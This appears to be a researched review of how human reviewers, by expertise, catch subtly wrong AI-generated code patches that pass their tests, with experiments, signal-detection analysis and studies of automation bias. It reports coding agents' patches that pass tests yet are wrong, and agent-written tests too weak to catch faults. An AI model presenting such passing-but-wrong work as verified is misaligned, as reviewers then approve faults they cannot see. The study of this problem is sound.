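# Reviewer expertise and the detection of subtly wrong machine-generated fixes

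## What a reviewer of a machine-generated fix has to judge

A machine-generated fix is a patch, or change to a program's source code, that software generates to repair a fault. People wrote nearly all patches by hand until researchers in automated program repair began building tools to generate them well over a decade ago. Large language models now do much of this work, often as coding agents that search a project's files, edit them, run the program and revise their edits based on the results.

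A patch normally goes through two checks, testing and code review, before it reaches the program's users. A test suite is a set of small programs that each run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. In code review, another person reads the lines that the patch removes and adds, then decides whether the change may enter the project. Machine-generated fixes are usually tested first, and the tool drops or reworks those that fail. The patches that reach a reviewer have therefore already passed the tests, so any remaining errors are ones that those tests do not detect.

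### Why a passing patch can be wrong

Suppose a function adds up the cost of an order. Some lines of the order lack a price or a quantity, and the function crashes on them when it should skip them. A repair tool offers this:

```python
def total_cost(prices, quantities):
    prices = [p for p in prices if p is not None]          # added
    quantities = [q for q in quantities if q is not None]  # added
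    return sum(p * q for p, q in zip(prices, quantities))

# the only test
assert total_cost([2, None, 5], [3, None, 1]) == 11
```

The test passes: 2 × 3 plus 5 × 1 is 11. But the patch deletes missing values from each list separately, which works only when price and quantity are missing on the same line. Take an order in which the second line lacks just its price, `total_cost([2, None, 5], [3, 4, 1])`. The right answer is still 11. The patched function returns 26, because the price 5 has moved up a place and now meets the quantity 4. Nothing crashes, so nobody gets a warning. (A correct patch would keep the lists aligned and skip the whole line.)

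*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a real case much like this one, in the Python charting library seaborn. The test for a repair to `PolyFit()`, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, covered only data in which x and y both had missing values. A wrong patch from an IBM coding agent passed that test.

A plausible patch passes all the tests available when somebody judges it, while a correct patch removes the fault and keeps the program's intended behaviour. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that the two differ because the intended behaviour covers the program's whole range of use, and a finite test suite samples only part of it. They also distinguish reproduction tests, which fail on the faulty program and pass once the reported fault is gone, from regression tests, which check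 that behaviour that worked before still works. A patch can pass the reproduction test and still be only partially correct, because it breaks something else or repairs only some cases of the fault.

Even a recorded test pass can be wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) examined SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can resolve real issues from public projects, and found that the software reading the test logs had missed many results. Better log-reading software revealed 64 erroneous patches that had been counted as passes in one subset of the benchmark, and 79 in another, overlapping subset.

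How many plausible patches are wrong depends heavily on the tool and the tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a rate of 92% to 98% for three early repair techniques. These wrong patches are called "overfitting" because they fit the tests without being a good general repair. Figures for language models are lower, but they come from different code and tests, so they do not establish a trend. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, researchers took patches that had passed machine-written tests and ran the benchmark's hidden tests on them, which the patch's author never saw. Of these patches, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed, though both models are now old. Another audit began with 877 patches that had already passed SWE-bench's own selection of tests. When researchers ran every test the projects' developers had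 written, they found that 68 of the patches were wrong. Stricter tests beforehand leave fewer wrong patches for the reviewer, and presumably subtler ones.

Coding agents also write tests, which a reviewer may see as evidence that the patch works, but this evidence can be very weak. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, replaced the body of a mail-handling function with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4's test for that function still passed, because it used a case in which the working function also returns zero.

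The best hint of how much remains to check in newer models' patches comes from *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), which had two language models compare patches that passed all of SWE-bench's tests with the developers' own fixes. One flagged 66% of the patches as functionally different and the other 62%, and such differences were more common in patches from more recent models. These percentages are not error rates, because a requirement often permits more than one behaviour. A common definition, given in *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automatic patch checking, is stricter and counts a plausible patch as correct only if it is equivalent in meaning to the developer's intended fix. The percentages do suggest that reviewers will often see patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the developers' fixes, and will have to decide whether the difference matters.

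### The four outcomes of a review

Reviewers can ask for changes or put questions to the author, but in the end they accept or reject. The patch in front of them is either wrong or correct. That gives four outcomes:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patch | False acceptance | Error caught |
| Correct patch | Good fix enters the project | False rejection |

False acceptance worries people most, because it puts a fault into the program with a human's approval. False rejection also does harm, because the old fault stays and somebody has to produce another repair. Experiments need to measure both errors, since a reviewer who rejects every patch never makes a false acceptance but shows no skill. If participants see only wrong patches, researchers cannot distinguish such a reviewer from one who is good at spotting faults.

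### Discrimination and caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, splits a reviewer's record into two parts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list industrial inspection and medical diagnosis among its uses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory applies to patch review in the same way.

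The idea is that every patch arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong patches arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap: some correct patches look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the two averages lie. Caution is how low the reviewer has set the threshold. The formulas are

d′ = z(share of wrong patches rejected) − z(share of correct patches rejected)

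c = −½ × [z(share of wrong patches rejected) + z(share of correct patches rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong patches from correct ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A reviewer with a negative c leans towards rejecting patches, and one with a positive c leans towards accepting them.

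Take two reviewers who each see the same 100 patches, 30 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches rejected | 80% | 60% |
| Correct patches rejected | 40% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.842 − (−0.253) ≈ 1.10 | 0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Patches accepted | 48 | 68 |
| Wrong patches among them | 6 | 12 |

A group of reviewers can accept more wrong patches than another without being worse at recognising them. For example, reviewer B may accept twice as many wrong patches as reviewer A because B requires stronger evidence before rejecting a patch, even though both are equally good at telling wrong patches from correct ones. If a study reports only false acceptances, readers cannot tell whether the groups differ in ability or in how much evidence they require.

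Accuracy doesn't settle which reviewer is better either, because it depends on how many patches are wrong. With 30 wrong patches out of 100, A makes the right decision on 66 and B on 74. If 70 were wrong and each reviewer's error rates stayed the same, A would get 74 right and B 66. Whose threshold is better depends on the stakes. With 30 wrong patches, A catches six more of them than B but rejects 14 more good ones, which may be worthwhile in code that handles payments but not in a script that formats dates.

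The distinction also affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality-control inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold for calling an item faulty, so remedies meant to improve their ability to detect faults would fail.

The same trade-off applies to automatic checkers. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well tests written by coding agents separate correct patches from wrong ones. One agent's tests caught 88.57% of the wrong patches, the highest rate of any agent, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. A reviewer with these rates would have a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.6, and so would be hardly better than A or B at telling correct patches from wrong ones, and far more inclined to reject patches.

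d′ is independent of caution only if reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of patch, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it with simple accept-or-reject data. Small samples also cause problems. A reviewer who rejects all five of the wrong patches in an experiment has a rejection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate before they can use it. Calibration, the match between reviewers' confidence and how often they are right, needs separate measures.

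### Two expectations about experience

Experience might be expected to raise d′. To see that the patch to `total_cost` is wrong, a reviewer has to think of the case where only one value is missing, and someone who has met misaligned lists before is more likely to do so. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that beginners are at special risk. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will not work, but a reviewer can approve a generated change that has already passed its tests while falsely believing they understand it. People with little competence tend to overrate their ability, so Spinellis expects junior programmers to accept more faulty code. This argument is based on general psychology, not on measurements of reviewers. Spinellis also thinks that model-written code looks right even when it is faulty,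 so experience could help less in finding its faults than in finding human mistakes.

The rival expectation is that experience makes reviewers more confident and more inclined to take shortcuts, so they miss errors. It rests on research into over-trust and automation bias in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. Over-trust means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Acting on a wrong cue is an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm is an error of omission.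 Accepting a wrong patch because every test passes has elements of both, since the reviewer acts on a misleading cue and fails to look for a fault that no test flagged.

Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term "automation bias" for cases where contrary evidence was within reach, so not every false acceptance qualifies. They separate people who never consult that evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. In review, barely reading the code should lower d′, since the reviewer then has little basis for telling correct patches from wrong ones. Reading the code but giving the machine the benefit of the doubt would mainly move c. Some people make the opposite error and reject good machine advice after seeing the machine make a mistake.

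Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies available at the time and concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Findings conflict on whether experts are less affected. In one study of pilots, the experienced ones made more errors of omission. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced 45.5%, so experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced got more than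 half of those images wrong.

Frequent agreement with an automatic aid does not by itself show over-trust. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had certified screeners and students look for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of each group with an automatic aid. The screeners were far better at telling bags with weapons from bags without them, with a d′ of 2.31 against 1.32. When the aid flagged a bag, the screeners agreed 76% of the time and the students 58%. About 75% of the flags were right, so the screeners' rate of agreement was close to the flags' accuracy. However, the aid never missed a weapon, so the experiment did not test the failure closest to a plausible but wrong patch, where the machine passes something bad as good.

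Whether experience seems to help a reviewer also depends on how it is measured. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI system had given it. The teachers least likely to object were the younger ones, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. The result therefore suggests that expertise helps if it is measured by age, but that it may make reviewers less likely to object if it is measured by qualifications.

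## How studies decide who is an expert and which fixes are wrong

Researchers who study programmers also measure expertise in different ways. In *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 2001 to 2010 on program comprehension experiments. Researchers used years of experience in 47 of the papers, education in 19 and participants' self-ratings in 12. In 39 papers they measured experience but did not explain how, and in 45 they did not mention it. To interpret a finding that experts caught or missed a wrong patch, readers need to know what made them experts and who decided that the patch was wrong.

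### Measures of expertise

Student or professional status is the easiest measure of expertise to record. A job usually exposes programmers to large, old programs and the consequences of a bad change, which coursework seldom does. But status is a poor guide to how long someone has been programming. In *Do you really code?*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) recruited 17 computer science students with 2 to 16 years of programming experience and 33 professionals with 2 to 30 years.

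Feigenspan and colleagues remark that students can be comparable to experts under certain conditions. This is most plausible for short, self-contained code in a language both groups know, and least plausible for a patch whose fault appears only in a large running system. Students can't stand in for professionals when the question is whether professional experience makes a difference. Some studies pool students and professionals. In the controlled experiment in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 66.3% of participants were professional developers, so its overall averages describe a mixed group.

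Years of experience are also easy to ask about, but they predict performance poorly. Feigenspan and colleagues gave 128 second-year students at three German universities 40 minutes for ten Java tasks, most of which involved working out what a piece of code would print. They compared each student's number of correct answers with their questionnaire responses. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), which also recorded brain activity and eye movements, made a similar comparison. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure puts people in exactly the same order as their performance and 0 means that it has no relation to performance.

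| Measure | Feigenspan and colleagues | *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* |
|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Years of professional programming | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Self-rating against peers or classmates | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Self-rating against a veteran (20 or 10 years) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Self-rated object-oriented experience | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The zero for professional years among students means little, since few of them had any. Feigenspan and colleagues thought that years might be a better measure for professionals. Danilova and colleagues cite a study in which 65 professional developers solved 19 Java tasks over two days. The link between experience and skill was strongest in the first year and had disappeared after about four years. If that holds generally, an experiment that compares developers with five and fifteen years of experience may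 be comparing people of similar skill. These findings concern writing or understanding code, though, and long experience could still help reviewers by giving them more past failures to remember.

Self-rating does best in the table, but it is far from precise. The two most useful questions in Feigenspan and colleagues' questionnaire together explained about 24% of the variation in students' scores. People who rate themselves highly may also be merely confident rather than skilled, and one side of the dispute about expertise holds that confidence makes reviewers careless. A study that picks its experts by self-rating could therefore find that "experts" over-trust machines only because it classed overconfident people as experts.

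A study at Microsoft uses job level to measure expertise, which has the advantage that somebody else made the assessment. However, managers promote people for design work, reliability and leadership as well as for programming, and levels differ between companies. The published version of *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* cites research in companies that found little correlation between seniority and programming skill.

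Screening tests mostly check whether a participant can program at all, rather than how expert they are. Danilova and colleagues tried 16 multiple-choice questions on several groups, including 52 people who listed programming as a skill on Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Of these, 42% got fewer answers right than the weakest of 50 people the researchers knew were programmers. The researchers recommended six of the questions, with a time limit on most of them because non-programmers could look up the answers. When they paid 47 non-programmers for each correct answer, 36 correctly identified what a compiler does.

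Language models have since made cheating much easier. Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, tried to replace the older questions. Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts*, reported that ChatGPT could get past the picture-based questions meant to resist it, and tested video and audio questions instead. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, advise researchers who pay for survey answers to invite only developers they already know.

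*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on adopting AI-generated code, recruited people with JavaScript experience using filters on the recruitment site Prolific. Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024) point out in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* that Prolific does not verify the skills its users claim. When they screened Prolific users by hand for two surveys of software teams, only 436 of 914 and 480 of 1,000 qualified. If people who falsely claim programming skills end up mainly in the novice group, experience will seem to help reviewers avoid accepting wrong fixes more than it does.

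Three other measures are closer to the reviewer's task. Security training should help with exploitable flaws, but it can mean an afternoon's lecture or years of professional work finding vulnerabilities, and it may not cover the type of flaw in the patch. Reviewing frequency measures practice at the task itself, but not whether reviewers found out which of their approvals were mistakes. Without that feedback, they may only have learned to approve faster. Past commits (recorded changes) to the project are the most direct sign of codebase familiarity, but this measure misses people who mainly review and includes people who last worked on the code years ago.

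### Two definitions from 2026

Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan an experiment on repairing vulnerabilities using language models. Participants rate their Python experience and their security experience from 1 to 5, and the researchers add the two ratings and split the participants at the median. A Python expert who has never fixed a vulnerability scores 5 + 1 = 6, and so does a security expert who is new to Python, although the two would probably miss different faults. The median also depends on the sample, so a score of 6 might fall in the upper half of a group of web developers and in the lower half of a group of security consultants.

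Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, relied on behaviour instead. They took 1,719 people who had submitted changes made with coding agents, divided each person's lifetime commits by the age of their GitHub account, and split the group at the median. This measure avoids the bias of self-ratings, but it produces odd rankings. Someone who made 600 commits over ten years averages 60 a year and ranks below a newcomer who made 100 in their first year. Asdaque and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "conflates activity with skill" and that a developer with long experience outside GitHub would count as inexperienced. The study also classified the people who submitted changes rather than those who reviewed them.

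The same person could easily be an expert under one definition and not the other. Neither definition measures familiarity with the codebase, because neither counts work on the particular project.

### Who decides that a patch is wrong

To score reviewers, researchers need to know which fixes are correct, and the obvious reference is the fix that the project's own developer wrote. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* used such fixes to generate random tests and ran them on 638 machine-made patches, treating the developer's version as the standard of correct behaviour. But there is often more than one correct way to repair a fault. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that its assessors considered correct. Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developer's patch, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the program. If a study counts only exact matches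 as correct, it will score a reviewer's approval of a valid alternative as a false acceptance.

Hidden tests tend to err by accepting wrong fixes, because they expose only the faults they exercise. Biolo and colleagues check in advance that their hidden security tests pass patches known to be correct and fail the original vulnerable code. This makes the tests less likely to reject a correct patch, but a wrong patch can still pass.

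People can judge whether a difference matters, which tests can't do. In research on repair tools, however, the tools' builders have often labeled the patches themselves, and they have an interest in the result. Repository studies frequently have no separate record of which changes are correct. Asdaque and colleagues report how many changes the maintainers accepted, but acceptance is the reviewers' own decision, so it can't show whether they decided correctly.

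### How far 35 professionals agreed

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested how reliable human labels are. They recruited 35 professional developers, nearly all from two large software companies, to judge 189 patches that eight repair tools had produced for 13 real Java projects. The developers were split into seven groups of five, and everyone in a group judged the same patches, so each patch received five judgements. A web page showed the machine's patch beside the original developer's fix, with links to the source files, the failing test and its output. The developers answered yes, no or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were equivalent in meaning.

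| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same label | 95 | 23 | 118 |
| All who gave a definite answer agreed | 132 | 23 | 155 |
| A majority agreed | 152 | 35 | 187 |

The five developers agreed unanimously on 118 patches, or 62%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.691 across pairs of developers, which is "substantial" on a common scale. On about half of the other 71 patches, only "I don't know" answers prevented unanimity. On the remaining 34, one developer said yes and another said no.

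These contradictions were more common among the patches that the majority considered correct. Of those 35 patches, 12 were called wrong by at least one developer, whereas only about 20 of the 152 that the majority considered wrong were accepted by anyone. Perhaps any visible difference from the developer's fix looked like a fault. Ordinary reviewers may well disagree more, because their job is harder without a correct fix to compare against.

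Some developers disagreed with the majority by mistake. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had been in the minority to look at the patch again, without telling them so. Eight replied, and five of those switched to the majority's answer. The other three had reasons for disagreeing, and one of them objected to a small difference that others might have ignored.

Of the 35 participants, 20 were juniors and 15 were seniors; their companies set the dividing line at three years of experience. Le and colleagues report no comparison of the two groups, so the study can't show whether seniors judge patches better. It does show how much a reviewer's score could depend on which labels are treated as correct. The tool builders' labels matched the majority's for 89% of the patches. Where both gave a definite label and disagreed, the builders had called ten wrong patches correct and only two correct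 patches wrong, as one would expect if they were slightly lenient. Two programs that generate tests did much worse, exposing 27 and 31 of the 152 wrong patches, or 51 between them. If those tests determined which patches counted as wrong, a reviewer who rejected all 152 would be marked as making 101 false rejections.

Errors in the answer key tend to make differences between reviewers look smaller. Suppose experts reject 90% of wrong patches and 10% of correct ones, while novices reject 70% and 30%. If a tenth of the patches labelled wrong are really correct, experts will appear to reject 82% of wrong patches and novices 66%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. The distortion is worse if the labellers missed subtle faults, because an expert who spots one is marked as rejecting a correct patch. Researchers could score only the patches on which all the labellers agreed, but those are probably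 the easiest, and expertise may matter most on the others. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain labels in the results, which at least lets readers see how each group did on the disputed patches.

### Three traps in comparing groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether a green "all tests pass" badge makes reviewers more likely to accept a wrong patch. Each reviewer judges one wrong patch, and half of them see the badge. There are 80 novices and, because experts are hard to find, only 40 experts. (The numbers are invented.)

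| | Accept without badge | Accept with badge | Increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 12 of 40 (30%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 25 points | 4 to 46 |
| Experts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 25 points | −5 to 55 |

The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. It excludes zero for the novices but not for the experts, so only the novices' result is statistically significant. The badge had exactly the same effect on both groups, and the experts' result is less certain only because there were fewer of them, so the difference in significance doesn't show that the badge misleads only novices.

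The right test compares the two effects directly. Here the difference is zero, with an interval of about 36 points either way, so the data don't show that experts are equally susceptible either. They could be far less susceptible, or far more. Biolo and colleagues' plan could lead to this mistake. They will test separately whether the more experienced and less experienced halves of their participants rate their assistance above a neutral midpoint, but they plan no test of one half against the other, though they do treat these tests as secondary.

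Avoiding the problem requires many reviewers. If the badge raised false acceptance by 25 points among novices and not at all among experts, researchers would need about 440 reviewers, half of them experts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Le and colleagues recruited 35 professionals for an hour each. Having each reviewer judge many patches helps, but thirty judgements from one expert provide less information than one judgement from each of thirty experts, because one expert's judgements all reflect the same habits.

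The third trap is an unrealistic share of wrong patches. In Le and colleagues' set, the majority considered 152 of 187 patches wrong, so a participant who answered "no" every time would have matched the majority on 81% of them. In the audit of patches that had passed SWE-bench's selection of tests, only 68 of 877 were wrong, so the same participant would have been right 8% of the time.

The same reviewing skill produces different results depending on the share of patches that are wrong. For example, a reviewer might reject 80% of wrong patches and 20% of correct ones. If 50 patches in 100 are wrong, this reviewer accepts 10 wrong patches and 40 correct ones, so a fifth of the accepted patches are wrong. If 10 in 100 are wrong, the reviewer accepts 74 patches, of which 2 are wrong, but 18 of the 26 rejected patches are correct.

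Reviewers may also adjust to how often the patches they see are wrong. They have reason to become more cautious if they notice that half the patches in an experiment are bad, and to relax after approving sound patches for weeks. An experiment full of wrong patches therefore probably understates how likely reviewers are to accept a wrong patch at work. It could also distort the comparison between experienced reviewers and novices. If experienced reviewers arrive with a threshold suited to mostly sound changes and novices arrive suspicious, the experienced reviewers may accept more of the wrong patches only because of that difference.

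## Classroom experiments with students and novice programmers

Researchers have tested in several ways how students handle machine-generated code. When reading the results, it helps to distinguish detection (noticing that code is wrong), acceptance (using the code, with or without doubts about it) and learning (being better at programming or reviewing afterwards). None of these experiments included experienced developers, so they do not show whether experts would do better.

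### Master's students and security patches

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, came closest to real patch review. They asked 72 computer science master's students at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to judge patches for seven real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. One vulnerability let attackers put their own scripts into a web page, and three others could make the program loop forever.

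Seven repair tools produced the 34 patches, four or five for each vulnerability. Six of the tools repair bugs of any kind, while the seventh, SeqTrans, specialises in security flaws. The tools date from 2016 to 2022, and none is a large language model. Every patch had passed all the available tests, and the students knew this. The researchers themselves classified 17 patches as wrong, 10 as partially correct and 7 as correct. "Partially correct" meant that the patch closed the vulnerability but might damage other behaviour.

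Most of the students had used Java at university, but 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so the researchers gave them 90 minutes of training. In a three-hour lab session, a code editor then highlighted each vulnerable line and listed the patches for it. The students labelled each patch wrong, partially correct or correct.

On average, they labelled 43% of the wrong patches wrong and 11% of them correct. They labelled only 24% of the correct patches correct. The paper also gives the number of students who chose each label for each patch, and those counts add up as follows:

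| Actual quality | Labelled wrong | Labelled partially correct | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

The counts give 67%, but the reported average is 43%, and they can't both be right for the same data. The shares in the last column are close to the reported averages, so they are safer to rely on.

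Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones, and that code review can therefore filter out bad patches. But a student with no skill would produce the same pattern by labelling nearly every patch "wrong". If "correct" counts as accepting a patch and the other two labels count as rejecting it, the students rejected 89% of the wrong patches and 76% of the correct ones. Treated as a single reviewer, the class would have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 and a bias (c) of about −1, which indicates a limited ability to tell wrong patches from correct ones and a very strong tendency to reject patches.

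The students therefore struggled most to recognise correct patches, which complicates the claim that novices simply accept too much. For a flaw that leaked information, 62 students labelled one of the correct patches wrong and only 4 labelled it correct. The students' comments suggest that someone who doesn't understand why the old code was there will probably find any deletion alarming. Three of the five patches for one of the endless loops were correct, but some students rejected all five. One of them objected that several patches "just remove parts of the code", while another student saw that the deleted loops served no purpose.

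The setting also encouraged suspicion. The students were taking a course on security experiments, the editor had just flagged a vulnerability, and they faced no penalty for wrongly rejecting a patch.

The students also had to choose one patch to adopt for each vulnerability, even for the two that had only wrong patches, so the number of wrong patches they adopted (281 in 511 choices) is a poor measure of trust. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch, the students picked a correct one 51% of the time, compared with 36% expected by chance. For the web page flaw, 45 of the 73 recorded choices went to the only correct patch out of four, but for the endless loop with three correct patches, the students did no better than chance.

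### The "security tool" label and the order of the list

SeqTrans patches received 185 of the 511 choices even before the students learned which tool specialised in security, although only one of the seven SeqTrans patches was correct. Papotti and colleagues suspect that something in the pattern of SeqTrans's changes appealed to the students.

In the second phase, the researchers truthfully told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool, and falsely told the other group the same about a general tool. All the students could then change their choices. In both groups, more students adopted patches from the tool labeled as a security tool. The truthful label was a bad guide to whether SeqTrans's patches were correct. The group that received it made 36 switches from one wrong patch to another, and 17 from a correct patch to a wrong one.

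Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to defer to a source with apparent expertise. That seems plausible, since the students had learned nothing new about the code. However, both groups received a label, so the experiment can't show how many students would have changed their minds anyway on a second look. Students with the false label switched more often than those with the true one, but the results varied too much to establish or rule out a difference in how persuasive the labels were.

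This kind of label makes reviewers more likely to accept all of a tool's patches, including the bad ones. It might affect experienced reviewers less because they have more knowledge to weigh against it, but it might affect them more if they have learned to rely on a tool's reputation.

The order of the list may also have mattered. Students took one of the first three patches in 72% of the recorded choices, compared with about 62% expected if position had made no difference. Papotti and colleagues compared the choices with a model of a student who reads down the list and takes the first patch that looks right. The model predicts nearly the same share for the first three patches, but it also predicts that the first patch will be chosen most often, whereas the students most often chose the second. The researchers conclude only that students may favour earlier patches. If reviewers stop at the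 first acceptable patch, they may miss a better one further down.

### Predicting what generated code does

Reviewers who don't understand a patch can reject it, but they have no sound basis for approving it. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested understanding directly in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*. Their 32 participants had completed one introductory Python course at Northeastern University. Each did five tasks, 160 in total, with functions written by Code Llama, a 2023 model.

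In each task, the students read a description of what a function should do and gave the output it should return for three inputs. Then they saw the generated function and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. An answer counted as a success only if all three outputs were right. The students succeeded with 59.3% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. Even when they had understood the description, they predicted the function's outputs correctly only 42% of the time.

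Half of the functions had bugs. One was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the words, but after sorting it reversed every word again. Given "dog" and "cat", it should return "god" and "tac", but it returns "dog" and "cat". A student who assumes the code works will predict "god" and "tac".

Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the function as for the description when the function returned something else. They did so even though Zi and colleagues had explicitly reminded them that the code might have bugs. Only three students said they had assumed the code worked as described. Zi and colleagues suggest that automation bias is the cause.

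Some students may have given these answers because they couldn't read the code. Eighteen reported not knowing some of the Python features, such as the `[::-1]` that reverses a word. They still had to enter something, and the intended output was a sensible guess. Jovchevski and colleagues' stricter definition of automation bias requires contrary evidence to be accessible, and it arguably wasn't accessible to students who couldn't follow the function.

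The same problem affects another result. The students did significantly better on correct functions than on buggy ones. But when a function is correct, its actual output is the intended output, so a student can succeed without reading the code. The gap therefore doesn't show that buggy code is harder to follow.

The 32.5% isn't a detection rate either, because students could sense that a function was wrong without being able to predict its output. Half of them described such cases, and ten of those 16 could say exactly where the function departed from its description. Those ten could have rejected it in a code review for the right reason. Zi and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accept or reject code, so their results concern one ability that reviewers need, not the decisions reviewers would make. They found no clear effect of programming experience, but they had few participants, all of them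 beginners.

### Repairing code after a failed test

Students do much better when they know that something is wrong. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, analysed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students on an introductory C course at the University of Auckland worked on five small exercises. The students described the program they wanted, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the code failed the platform's hidden tests, the students saw it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the same model inserted a small fault, and the platform checked that the altered program still ran but failed a test. An injected bug might increase a counter by 2 instead of 1, or start a loop one position outside the array.

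When the first program had an injected bug, the students solved the problem with their next prompt or round of edits 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for natural bugs. An injected bug is added to a correct program, so a tiny change is enough to repair it. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for injected bugs and 24 for natural ones. Many natural bugs arose because the student had described the task badly, and fixing these could mean rewriting the program. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't mean that students are better at spotting injected bugs.

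The measure of success also favors students who simply asked the model to try again. Because the platform put a fault into nearly every correct program, Pădurean and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the model's new code would have passed before the fault was added. After an injected bug, the model had already solved the exercise once and would probably do so again, almost regardless of what the student wrote. Edits are a better measure of the students' own ability. The gap was smaller for edits but still large, with 92.2% succeeding after injected bugs and 63.3% after natural ones.

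In both cases the students already knew that the code was wrong, because they could see that it had failed a test. The course staff had also warned them to expect mistakes, and the students could rerun the program after each change. The experiment therefore measures how well students repair faulty code, not whether they notice the fault. A plausible patch passes every available test, so its reviewer gets no such warning. About half of the students said afterwards that bugs had been easy to locate and fix, but they had failing tests to guide them.

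Pădurean and colleagues planted faults because current models often solve beginners' exercises correctly, which gives students little reason to read the code. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, produced a correct first program in about half the sessions, and newer models err less often on such tasks. Students today will meet fewer wrong answers than the participants in these experiments did, but that doesn't make them better at recognising one.

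### Do weaker students accept more and gain less?

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) argued that generative AI speeds up students who are already doing well but can make things worse for those who struggle. They watched 21 students on a first programming course write a short C++ program that reports whether a list has more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. Ten students had difficulties, such as solving the wrong problem or following a misleading suggestion. Those who struggled reportedly accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% for the others.

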